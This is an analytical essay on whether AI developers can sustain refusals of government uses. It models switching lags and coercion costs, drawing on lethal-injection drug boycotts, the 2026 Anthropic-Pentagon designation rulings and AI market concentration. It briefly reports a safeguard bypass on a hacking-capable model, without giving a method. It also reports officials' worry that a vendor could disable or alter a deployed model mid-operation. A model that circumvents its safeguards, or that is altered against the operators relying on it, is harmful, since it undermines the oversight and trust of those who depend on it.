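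Hospira had already run short of the drug because the supplier of its active ingredient stopped making it, as Scientific American's *Death-Row Drug Dilemma* explains. The shortage delayed scheduled executions. Hospira planned to restart production near Milan, but the Italian authorities demanded a guarantee that nobody would use the drug for executions. The company couldn't control where wholesalers' customers sent the drug, and it had no American plant that could make it, according to Correctional News' *Hospira Scraps Lethal Injection Drug* (2011). On January 21, 2011, Hospira discontinued the drug. It said it couldn't risk liability in Italy, so a foreign government was largely responsible for the refusal.

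Some states quickly found substitutes during the shortage. Oklahoma switched to pentobarbital, a drug used to euthanize animals, and Nebraska bought thiopental from India, according to the Death Penalty Information Center. Then the substitutes became harder to buy. German drug companies agreed to block exports of thiopental to the United States at their health minister's request, as Stafford reported. Lundbeck, the Danish maker of pentobarbital, restricted its distribution in the summer of 2011. By the time Pfizer acted in May 2016, all 25 companies with federal approval to make potential execution drugs had declared their opposition, according to *Pfizer blocks sales of its drugs for executions* (Dyer, 2016).

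Pfizer restricted sales of seven drugs to buyers who promised not to resell them to prisons for lethal injections, according to Prison Legal News' *Pfizer Deals Blow to Lethal Injections*. In *Pfizer says it’s blocking use of drugs for lethal injections*, WHYY expected the restriction to have little immediate effect, partly because Hospira, which Pfizer bought in 2015, already prohibited such use.

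Under the formula for independent developers, if each of the 25 drug companies had been 90% likely to refuse, the chance that all would refuse was 0.9^25, or about 7%. Refusal was easier because the companies faced the same pressure from European governments, doctors and campaigners, and because they gave up almost no money. California estimated the drugs for one execution at about $4,193, according to BioSpace's *Pfizer Joins 24 Other Companies in Blocking Use of 7 Drugs*. At that price, the drugs for all 43 US executions in 2011 would have cost about $180,000. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, so a rival developer had a much stronger reason to step in.

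### Fewer executions, then new suppliers and new methods

The United States carried out 46 executions in 2010, 20 in 2016 and 11 in 2021. The drug shortage caused only part of this fall. The number had already halved by 2010 from 98 in 1999, juries were imposing fewer death sentences, and the pandemic interrupted executions in 2020 and 2021.

The delay is clearer in South Carolina. The state's execution drugs expired in 2013, and it could not buy more for about ten years. In 2023 the legislature passed a law to conceal suppliers' identities, and the state had pentobarbital within months. It resumed executions in September 2024, after a 13-year gap.

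Other states had used secrecy much earlier. Many turned to compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order and don't need federal approval for each product. In May 2016, Missouri refused to say in court whether its pentobarbital came from such a pharmacy or from a licensed manufacturer, according to The New York Times' *Pfizer Blocks the Use of Its Drugs in Executions* (2016). In a 2014 email, California's prison department discussed paying $500,000 for 200 grams of one drug, on condition that nobody disclosed the seller's name. Secrecy protects small pharmacies from boycotts and protests, and makes it harder for a manufacturer to find out which wholesaler broke a promise not to resell.

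States also looked for methods that didn't need the drugs. Alabama authorized execution by nitrogen gas in 2018 and first used it in January 2024. The prisoner breathes nitrogen through a mask and dies from lack of oxygen. Louisiana followed in March 2025, the same month that South Carolina used a firing squad. Nitrogen makes up most of the air, and many companies sell it for uses such as welding and food packaging, so a few sellers can't cut off the supply. By 2025 the United States was again carrying out more than 40 executions a year, most of them still by injection. The drug makers' refusal had prevented some executions for years, but states determined to resume them eventually did.

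### How far this carries over to AI

Of the patterns in these industries, the long delays in replacing a supplier apply least to AI. A new spacecraft needs factories and years of test flights, and a new drug plant needs regulators' approval, but a willing AI developer with a good enough model needs only more computers. An AI company's refusal could constrain a government for years only if no willing developer had a good enough model and building one took that long.

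A hard-to-replace AI developer can expect some of the protection that SpaceX had. For example, the National Security Agency reportedly used Mythos while the Pentagon was removing Claude. But this protection lasts only as long as the developer's lead, and governments start looking for other suppliers once they notice the dependence. Those suppliers may need only months to catch up in AI, compared with perhaps a decade in rocketry.

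Starlink resembles a closed AI model that runs on the developer's servers. Both are continuing services, and whoever controls them can limit some uses without ending the rest. The limits on Ukraine's drones, for example, applied only above a certain speed. The United States avoids some of this risk by owning Starshield systems. A government could get similar protection by running a model on its own computers, but an ally that buys American models through the cloud would be in Ukraine's position.

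Open-weight models could fill the same role as compounding pharmacies. A small contractor can download one and set it up for a government without the original developer knowing. If the contract is classified, staff and customers can't protest against the contractor because they don't know who it is. An analyst who counts only well-known developers may therefore miss the supplier that makes a refusal ineffective.

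The states' use of nitrogen suggests another addition to the method. An analyst should ask whether the government can reach its goal without a frontier model at all. If it can, the lag is the shorter of two waits:

L = min(months to find another supplier, months to set up another method)

The ministry that wants profiles of ten million residents could hire clerks to compile them. If a clerk could compile one in 30 minutes, the job would take 5 million hours, or about 2,800 clerks working for a year. At $50,000 each, they would cost about $140 million, compared with $10 million to $100 million for one pass with Claude Opus 5.5 at October's prices. A determined ministry could pay that, and the refusal would then only delay the profiles by the time needed to hire the clerks and any extra time they took.

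The same substitution wouldn't work for the 100 million cameras in Dwarkesh Patel's example, which produce 864 billion frames a day. If a person could check one frame a second, the government would need 30 million people, each working eight hours every day. It could still track cars with license-plate readers, which don't need a frontier model.

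## When the government forces the company instead of switching

A government that can't replace a developer with another company or with clerks can still try to force the developer to comply. Doing so has a coercion cost, K, which includes the expense and delay of going to court, the political damage, and whatever the government loses because an unwilling company does worse work.

### The three-way rule

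If coercion works, the government gets the model without limits, so K is its whole loss. A refusal therefore holds only when accepting it costs less than both alternatives:

cH < mL + S and cH < K

If the government also objects to vendor limits in principle, the analyst adds P to the left side of both conditions.

Suppose a restriction costs the government $1 million a month for 24 months, so cH is $24 million. Switching would cost $4 million a month for five months plus a one-off $8 million, or $28 million in total. If K, the cost of forcing the company, is $40 million, accepting the restriction is cheapest and the refusal holds. If K is $15 million, the government forces the company to comply, and the refusal fails even though the market is the same.

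Fewer rivals usually mean a longer lag, which raises the switching loss but doesn't change K. The table varies only the lag and keeps the monthly and one-off costs the same.

| Lag (L) | Switching loss | Costliest restriction that holds if K = 40 | Costliest restriction that holds if K = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 5 months | 28 | 28 | 15 |
| 8 months | 40 | 40 | 15 |
| 12 months | 56 | 40 | 15 |
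| 24 months | 104 | 40 | 15 |

A longer lead stops helping the developer once the switching loss reaches K, which happens at a lag of:

L = (K − S) / m

That is eight months if K is 40 and less than two months if K is 15. Past that point, a developer could not insist on a more burdensome restriction even if it lost every remaining rival. Only courts, legislators and public opinion can help it further, by raising K.

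Coercion can also fail. Suppose an attempt costs the government 15 and has a 50% chance of working, and the government accepts the restriction if it fails. The expected cost is 15 + 0.5 × 24 = 27, which is more than the 24 it would lose by accepting at once. At these costs, coercion is worth trying only if it has at least a 62.5% chance of success. A company known to be stubborn therefore has some protection even under weak laws.

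### What the US government tried in 2026

The US government threatened or used several tools against Anthropic in 2026, and most of them could not have given it an unrestricted model.

| Tool | Effect on the company | Would the government get the model? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Must accept and prioritize government orders | Possibly | Hegseth threatened it in February |
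| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Loses work on national security systems | No | A judge set it aside in August |
| Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Loses work on the department's information systems | No | An appeals court upheld it in September |
| Export controls | Can't give foreigners access | No | Imposed June 12, withdrawn June 30 |
| Presidential memo | Can't disable or change a model that troops depend on | It keeps what it has | Issued in June |

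The Defense Production Act comes closest to pure compulsion. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Hegseth threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and make it provide its services without the restrictions. It isn't clear that the act allows this. It lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other customers, but the regulations under it allow a supplier to reject an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms, and the government could have replied that a policy negotiated for one customer isn't a regular term. No court has had to decide, because the government chose to exclude the company instead.

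Even a successful order would have had limited value. Because the two prohibitions were only contractual, officials who wanted to use the department's existing models for surveillance could have broken the contract and faced a legal claim. They needed the next model from Anthropic, and it is much harder to force researchers to build a good one.

President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude and, in the same post, threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during the six-month handover. He wrote that he would use the "Full Power of the Presidency to make them comply", although Anthropic had already offered to help.

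The June memo addresses a different fear, that a vendor might withdraw a model mid-operation. According to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026), the memo bars vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves first. A developer can still decline a new contract, but it has much less power once the military relies on its product.

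### One company, two designations

On March 3, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two similar laws, which differ in whom they cover and what they require.

Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Section 4713, part of a 2018 law, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its function. Companies can challenge an exclusion under the 2018 law only in the D.C. Circuit, so the dispute went to two courts.

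The department gave its reasons in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael. He argued that AI models are opaque and easy to manipulate, and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change the model's behavior during a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed its red lines. He added that Anthropic had asked for a role in approving operations and had questioned the use of Claude in one of them. He also complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

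Some of these reasons are stronger than others. A military has cause to worry about a supplier that trains every new version of a system the military can't fully inspect. But the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use was wrong, and the government stopped defending it in court. The "approval role" was Anthropic's offer to let the department call and ask for an exception to a red line.

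Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the company didn't meet the definition in section 3252 and that the government had denied it a fair process and punished it for its speech. The evidence included the timing of the punishment, which came the day after Amodei publicly rejected the department's terms. Hegseth had also accused the company of "arrogance," and the memorandum cited the company's statements to the press.

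The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. Lin didn't believe this. The restrictions had been in place for two years, and in that time the department had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a possible contract, which he would hardly have written if he thought he was dealing with a saboteur.

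The remedy was narrower than the criticism. Lin protected Anthropic from punishment by blocking the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors cut all ties with the company. But her preliminary injunction in March had expressly left the department free to move to other vendors by lawful means, and the court did nothing to keep it as a customer.

### What the appeals court allowed

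On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On that reading, a company that trains its model not to do certain things is manipulating the product to deny a function, even if it does so openly.

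The majority accepted that Anthropic had no remote switch. It was concerned about future versions, because the department has to keep replacing its models and Anthropic shapes each new one. Defense News quotes the opinion on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail. The court also rejected the retaliation claim because, in its view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

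Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that the law was meant for subversive acts carried out by deception, not for "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), she also warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

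That warning seems right about the majority's definition. OpenAI also trains limits into its models, and it runs software on its own servers that can block the department's requests as they come in. If shaping what a model will do counts as manipulation, OpenAI does more of it than Anthropic did. The department accepted OpenAI's terms, but the ruling would make it easier to punish the company if they later had a dispute.

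The two decisions don't formally conflict. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. In practice, though, the government needed only one of its designations to survive. If each of two legal tools has a 60% chance of failing in court, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that both fail is 36%. An analyst estimating K should therefore give more weight to the government's strongest legal tool than to its average one.

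The harm from the surviving designation depends on its scope. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, Justice Department lawyers conceded that the section 3252 designation let military contractors keep using Claude for other work, and even use it under a general license to write software for a national security system. If the surviving designation works similarly, it does far less harm than the ban Hegseth first announced.

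The effect on other companies may matter more. Lin observed that a public example works by deterring third parties, in this case other AI companies and contractors. This makes switching easier, so a government can gain from coercion even if the company it punishes still refuses. If two other companies decide independently and the punishment lowers each one's chance of refusing from 80% to 50%, the chance that both refuse falls from 64% to 25%.

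The D.C. Circuit's ruling may also make companies quieter. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* predicts that contractors will be more careful about publicizing disputes with the department. But Lin's First Amendment ruling protected Anthropic because it had spoken publicly. A company that refuses in private would have a weaker First Amendment claim and no public support to make coercing it politically risky.

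On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). If the court reverses this ruling, K will rise for every developer that supplies the US government.

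### The export-control letter

On June 12, the government sent Anthropic a letter that placed its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls. These controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, even those in the United States, so they covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as customers abroad. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality. The government withdrew the letter on June 30.

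The government was concerned about security because someone had found a way around the safeguards on a model with strong hacking abilities, and foreign attackers might have used it. Anthropic answered that the flaw was narrow and that other companies' models could find the same software vulnerabilities, which made it hard to explain why the government had acted against only one developer. The stated reason had nothing to do with the Pentagon contract, so the episode is weak evidence of retaliation and better evidence of what the government can do to a developer.

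It can act very fast. The letter took two of Anthropic's best products off the market for 18 days. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic got its first injunction 27 days after Hegseth's announcement, which was quick for a federal court. A government that can impose heavy losses for two or three weeks may get what it wants before any judge rules. The legal part of K is therefore small for tools like this one, even if the courts would eventually reject them.

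Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, two critics of AI regulation, compared the power to a sword hanging over every lab. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* reproduces their prediction that unexplained export controls would make companies slow to release new models. Such delays would also hurt the government, and that harm is part of K. K also includes the loss of Mythos 5 at parts of the National Security Agency that same month.

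### Why indispensable companies attract control

Long before AI, governments tried to control companies they depended on. *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), by the economist Raymond Vernon, describes how this happened to foreign mining and oil companies, a pattern known as the obsolescing bargain. A country that wants a mine has to offer generous terms, because the company can invest elsewhere. After building the mine, the company can't move it, and local people gradually learn to run it. The government then raises taxes, rewrites the contract or takes over the mine.

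Suppose, for example, that a mine costs 100 to build and then earns 30 a year for ten years, before tax. Ignoring interest, the company won't build unless it keeps at least 100 of the 300, so the government can take at most 200. The company loses this bargaining power once it builds the mine the government wanted, because it will then keep operating for any profit at all, and the government can take nearly 300.

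A model installed on a government's own servers is like the finished mine, because the developer has delivered the valuable part and can't take it back. But a model loses value much faster than a copper deposit, because a better model arrives within months, and the government needs the developer's cooperation to get it. Stephen Kobrin's *Testing the Bargaining Hypothesis in the Manufacturing Sector in Developing Countries* (1987) found little sign of the obsolescing bargain among manufacturers, and explained this partly by their changing technology. A frontier developer is in a similar position as long as it keeps improving its models, but if progress slowed, its position would be more like a mining company's.

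Vernon's companies had another advantage that Anthropic lacks, because they were foreign and could choose another country before they invested. Anthropic's staff and offices and most of its computers are already under American law, so the US government doesn't have to wait for the company to commit itself.

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain why a state might want to control a company for reasons beyond any single contract. Many global networks run through a few hubs. A state with legal power over a hub can collect information from everyone who uses it (the "panopticon effect") or cut rivals off (the "chokepoint effect"). Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. The United States used SWIFT's data to trace terrorist financing after 2001, and SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under pressure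 from the United States and the European Union.

The leading American AI developers are becoming hubs of this kind. Constantin reports that in June, developers in India lost access to Anthropic's models overnight because of a decision in Washington that had nothing to do with them. The US government may not have intended this as pressure on India, but every government could now see that the United States had this power and would have less of it if the world's users were spread across thirty developers in ten countries.

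This makes concentration riskier for a refusing company than the three-way rule suggests. If control of a hub is worth B to the government, apart from the disputed use, the net cost of coercion is K − B. In the earlier example, the refusal held with K at 40. If B is 20, the net cost falls to 20, which is less than the 24 the government would lose by accepting the refusal, so the refusal fails. Concentration raises the cost of switching, but it also raises B, so it can lower the net cost of coercion.

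### Coercion and capture

Capture is a slower process than coercion, in which a company comes to share the government's interests and no longer wants to refuse. (Political scientists more often use the word for the reverse, when an industry comes to control its regulator, and both can happen at once.) While coercion overcomes a refusal, capture lowers r, the chance that a company will refuse, in the formula for joint refusal.

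Governments most often force a company through its contracts. A developer can afford to lose military contracts that bring in 0.2% of its revenue. If they bring in 40%, its employees, investors and whole departments depend on the next renewal, so officials can pressure it without threatening anything.

Equity stakes give the government influence inside the company. In August 2025 the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, paying mostly with grants it had already promised. It got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. But two weeks earlier President Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive resign, and he dropped the demand as the two sides reached a deal. A government can evidently coerce a company and gain influence inside it in the same negotiation.

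People also move between the government and AI companies. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives, including senior figures at Meta, OpenAI and Palantir, part-time lieutenant colonels. OpenAI recently hired a former Army secretary, and Anthropic engineers reportedly worked inside the National Security Agency. These ties have legitimate uses, since soldiers and engineers need to understand each other, but they also make it awkward to refuse a request when it comes from a colleague.

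Capture is harder to detect than coercion because it leaves no dispute to study. An outside analyst can check how much of the company's revenue comes from the government, what voting rights the government holds, if any, and whether the company has ever turned down government work it could have done. It is a bad sign if a company weakens its published limits when nobody has publicly threatened it. Google's removal of its weapons pledge in 2025 fits that description, although ordinary commercial competition could also explain it.

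### China as a case of low K

The Chinese government risks very little by coercing a developer. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work. A company that objected could not appeal to an independent court or make its case in a free press.

Chinese executives also know what happened to Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, after he criticized the country's financial regulators in an October 2020 speech. Within days, the authorities halted what would have been the largest stock offering in history, by Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group. The following April, regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, or about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market position. The government had real complaints about both companies, so the speech may not have been the only cause, but few executives would want to risk similar treatment.

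The Chinese state also routinely captures companies. In 2021 a fund with links to China's internet regulator bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and got the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. Most large private companies in China also have Communist Party committees.

If K is 2 in the earlier example, a restriction holds only if the government loses less than 2 from it over the whole contract. The number of frontier developers in China hardly affects this, because the government would get the use it wanted from any developer that could supply it. The number still affects how good the models are, because a government can't order a company to have a capability it lacks.

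K isn't zero even in China. The campaign against technology companies frightened investors, and Beijing later softened it when the economy slowed. Companies can also comply slowly or badly without openly refusing. Outsiders wouldn't see this resistance, so the absence of any public refusal like Anthropic's shows that open refusal is too dangerous, but it is weak evidence of what the executives think.

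### Whether dependence protects a company

One objection to the three-way rule is that a government wouldn't risk attacking a company it can't do without, and the cases partly support this. The White House left most of SpaceX's contracts alone once officials saw how few alternatives they had. While the Pentagon was calling Anthropic a danger, other officials wanted its newest model, Mythos. According to Lin's order, senior White House staff discussed working with Anthropic on the model in April, seven weeks after the president had promised never to do business with the company again.

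But in these cases, the government's dependence on companies protects them from exclusion. A government that bans a supplier it can't replace suffers the switching loss itself, so the threat of a ban becomes less believable the longer switching would take. Compulsion, by contrast, lets the government keep the supplier, and it becomes more attractive as the alternatives get worse.

Dependence can weaken a company's position in court. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the department gets "vital AI technology" during a war. At the oral argument in May, Judge Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The more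 vital and less predictable a judge thinks a model is, the more reason the judge has to leave decisions about it to the military, in which case a more capable model lowers K.

Dependence does raise K when the government depends on researchers, because making them do their best work is harder than taking over a product. Suppose the legal and political damage from coercing a developer is 15, and some of its best researchers then leave. If the government loses another 1 a month for 24 months because the models are weaker, K is 15 + 24 = 39. The refusal holds again, because the government loses only 24 by accepting it. This protection depends on whether researchers would quit and whether they would have somewhere else to go. If only one or two developers were left at the frontier, a researcher who wanted to stay in the field might have to work for a company that had already given in.

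## Whether rising costs leave fewer developers at the frontier

A researcher's choice of employers and a government's choice of suppliers both depend on how many companies can afford to stay near the frontier. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Few companies can afford this, but the market they are competing for has also grown enormously.

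### High fixed costs and cheap copies

A developer pays to train a model once, however many customers it gets, and can then serve each customer fairly cheaply. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million. It also reports that OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens for text from GPT-4o, which was probably close to what the text cost to produce.

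Suppose a model costs $130 million to train and $10 per million tokens to run. A developer that sells one trillion tokens has an average cost of $140 per million. A developer that sells 100 trillion has an average cost of about $11 per million. The larger developer can charge $20 and make a large profit, while the smaller one goes bankrupt. Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one producer can serve all of it more cheaply than two or more could.

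Most markets with high fixed costs still have room for several firms. Suppose customers spend a fixed total of S a year on frontier models, N equal developers share it, and each has to spend F a year to stay at the frontier. In the standard model behind the concentration index, a firm's markup as a share of the price is its market share divided by the elasticity of demand. The elasticity is 1 when total spending is fixed, so each developer takes in S/N and keeps 1/N of that:

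profit before fixed costs = S / N²

New developers enter as long as this covers F, which gives the largest number the market can support:

N = √(S / F), rounded down

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion a year in August 2026. The table uses that figure and twice that amount for S.

| Yearly cost of staying at the frontier (F) | Developers supported by $105 billion | Developers supported by $210 billion |
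|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 4 | 6 |
| $10 billion | 3 | 4 |
| $20 billion | 2 | 3 |
| $40 billion | 1 | 2 |

Supporting twice as many developers takes four times the revenue, because each one gets a smaller share of sales and a thinner margin.

These numbers are only illustrative. The $105 billion leaves out Google, Meta and the Chinese developers. Anthropic's $40 billion is too high an estimate of F, because much of it pays for serving customers, a cost that rises with sales.

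The formula also assumes that developers don't start a price war. Korinek and Vipra thought in 2024 that prices were close to the cost of running the models. If that continued, no developer would earn back its training costs from customers, and in the long run only one could survive. More have survived because investors accept losses in the hope of later profits, and because Google, Meta and Amazon can fund AI from their other businesses.

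### Why a bigger market may not bring more firms

The formula treats F as given, but AI developers choose how much to spend on improving their models. The economist John Sutton showed why this matters in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), which compares twenty food and drink markets in six countries. A sunk cost is money a firm can't get back if it leaves the market. For a salt producer, it is mostly the cost of a plant, which Sutton calls exogenous because technology determines it. As the salt market grows, more producers can cover this cost, and the market becomes less concentrated.

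A soft-drink company can also spend on advertising to make customers prefer its product. This is an endogenous sunk cost, because the firms decide how large it is. When the market grows, winning customers from a rival becomes more valuable, so every firm spends more. The extra revenue funds these bigger budgets, which a newcomer has to match to compete. American supermarkets follow the same pattern. A bigger city has larger stores with more products, but about the same small number of leading chains.

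Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, work through an example of Sutton's model. Each firm has to spend 101 to enter, and can spend more to raise its quality, u, above the basic level of 1:

F = 101 + 150(u² − 1)

Solving their model at three market sizes gives these results:

| Market size | Firms if F stays at 101 | Firms if they compete on quality | Spending per firm if they compete on quality |
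|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 101 |
| 4,000 | 6.3 | 2.7 | 539 |
| 16,000 | 12.6 | 2.6 | 2,290 |

A result of 2.6 means that two firms can make a profit but a third can't. When the market grows 16-fold, spending per firm rises almost 23-fold and the number of firms falls slightly. Similarly, in Etro's (2014) model, where firms spend on research to cut their costs, the number of firms rises with market size at first and then falls.

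More firms survive in a very large market when the cost of quality rises more steeply, because a leader can't easily outspend everyone if each improvement costs far more than the one before it. In Ford and Stern's example, the u² term quadruples when quality doubles, and the number of firms settles at 2.6. With an exponent of 4, the term would grow 16-fold and the number of firms would settle at 3.7. With an exponent of 8, it would settle at 5.8.

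It isn't clear which of these cases AI resembles. Developers have found that each equal gain in performance usually requires multiplying the amount of computing, which suggests that costs rise steeply. But customers may pay much more for a slightly better model, especially if it can finish a job that the next-best model can't, and then even a steep cost is worth paying.

Having fewer firms isn't necessarily bad for customers. In Ford and Stern's example, quality rises faster than price, so buyers get better value as the market grows. But better value doesn't help a government if no supplier will sell to it for the use it wants.

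### Barriers to entry, in 2023 and since

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) made an early case that AI tends toward natural monopoly, at a time when OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. They expected one or a few producers at the frontier and intense competition among weaker models, where entry is much easier.

Computing was the largest obstacle for newcomers. Microsoft had reportedly spent $1.2 billion on a supercomputer for OpenAI. Vipra and Korinek thought that sum was too small to keep rivals out for long, but expected the cost to become a real barrier as models grew. Newcomers also needed data, and the best data often belonged to large technology companies. They had to hire researchers away from the leaders, usually at higher pay. They could also learn less from published work, since OpenAI and Google had stopped disclosing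 the size and design of their best models.

Fourteen months later, Korinek and Vipra's update described a very different market. By November 2024, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers. OpenAI's best model was still first, but it would beat fourth-placed Anthropic's only about 58% of the time. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which showed that the barriers to entry, though real, could be overcome with a billionaire's money.

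The update kept the original worry. For a market of a given size, rising costs shrink the number of developers it can support, but the market was growing too, and Korinek and Vipra couldn't tell which would grow faster. The formula above shows how much depends on this. Each year, N changes by a factor of:

√(growth in revenue / growth in costs)

If revenue tripled every year and the cost of staying at the frontier quadrupled, a market that now supports 3.2 developers would support 2.1 after three years. If revenue quadrupled and costs tripled, it would support 5.0.

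Revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI has recently grown about as fast as their costs or faster. Josh You finds that computing spending grows about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. According to You and Bye, the two companies' combined revenue tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025, and grew another 3.5-fold by August 2026, though Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter.

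Later work still warns of concentration. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, argues that the industry seems likely to become less competitive because large companies control computing, data, leading models and the products through which people use them. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* raises the same concern but also reports many new entrants. It counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, but most of the 47 are far from the frontier.

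*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a model with more users collects more data, which improves the model and attracts more users, and that beyond a certain point this loop pushes the industry toward natural monopoly. The record since 2023 is evidence against a strong loop. ChatGPT has had far more users than Claude throughout, yet Anthropic caught up with OpenAI in capability and, by August 2026, had passed it in reported revenue. (The revenue comparison favors Anthropic somewhat, because Anthropic counts the share of sales that goes to cloud companies and OpenAI doesn't.) Korinek and Vipra also note that data from users isn't the main source of improvement.

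### What it costs to compete in 2026

Leading developers don't publish the cost of a training run, so outsiders have to extrapolate. Korinek and Vipra report that spending on computing for frontier training has grown about 3.1-fold a year. Three years of growth at that rate from Gemini Ultra's $130 million gives:

$130 million × 3.09³ ≈ $3.8 billion

A frontier run in 2026 may therefore cost a few billion dollars, but this is a rough guess, and it covers only the final run, not the earlier experiments or salaries. Four more years of growth at the same rate would bring the cost to about $350 billion, so growth will probably have to slow. That would help the developers that are behind, because the gap between their budgets and the leaders' would stop growing.

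Developers' long-term spending commitments are much larger than the cost of any single training run. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, about $448 billion of it before the end of 2030. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) puts OpenAI's computing commitments at $750 billion.

Investors have so far been willing to fund the rising costs. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March and was seeking about $30 billion more in October, at a valuation above $1.4 trillion (吕, *OpenAI抢跑融资、Anthropic账单压顶*, 2026). Anthropic raised $65 billion in May, and its stock market listing in November raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). After the underwriters bought extra shares, the total reached 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5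 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The company was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading (The Straits Times, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026).

Anthropic's losses are a poor measure of what it costs to compete. The company lost $23.3 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $17 billion. Rubio-Licht attributes the loss largely to computing, but computing cost less than $10 billion that quarter. According to 吕, about $72 billion of the company's $80.7 billion loss in the first half of the year came from accounting charges on convertible notes and similar financing. The third-quarter loss may include similar charges.

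### What could reduce the number

A developer that has promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing may have to merge or stop competing at the frontier if its revenue stops growing. Financing had already become more expensive by October. Funds linked to Blackstone planned to lend $9 billion, at a yield above 10%, for chips that Anthropic would use. Google and Meta can survive a bad year more easily because they have profits from other businesses.

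The chip market is even more concentrated than AI development. Nvidia had about 90% of the market for the main type of AI chip in 2023, according to the OECD. Google designs its own chips, and the Blackstone deal would pay for Anthropic to use them. Using them reduces Anthropic's dependence on Nvidia, but it makes Google, another frontier developer, a major supplier to Anthropic. A government could then put pressure on Anthropic through Google.

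Researchers tend to move to companies with more computing power, because they want to work where they can train the best models. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the startup Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a license. Amazon made a similar deal with the startup Adept, and Google made one with Character.ai. Each deal made it less likely that a small developer would reach the frontier, although none was formally a takeover.

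A merger can make joint refusal less likely even when it doesn't reduce the number of developers. In February 2026, xAI became part of SpaceX. The merger may have kept xAI at the frontier, because SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June. But xAI now belongs to a company that earns billions from government launch contracts, which gives it one more reason not to refuse the government.

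AI itself may be the strongest force concentrating the market. A developer with a better model can use it to build the next one faster, which Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop. If the loop is strong, a small lead could become very large.

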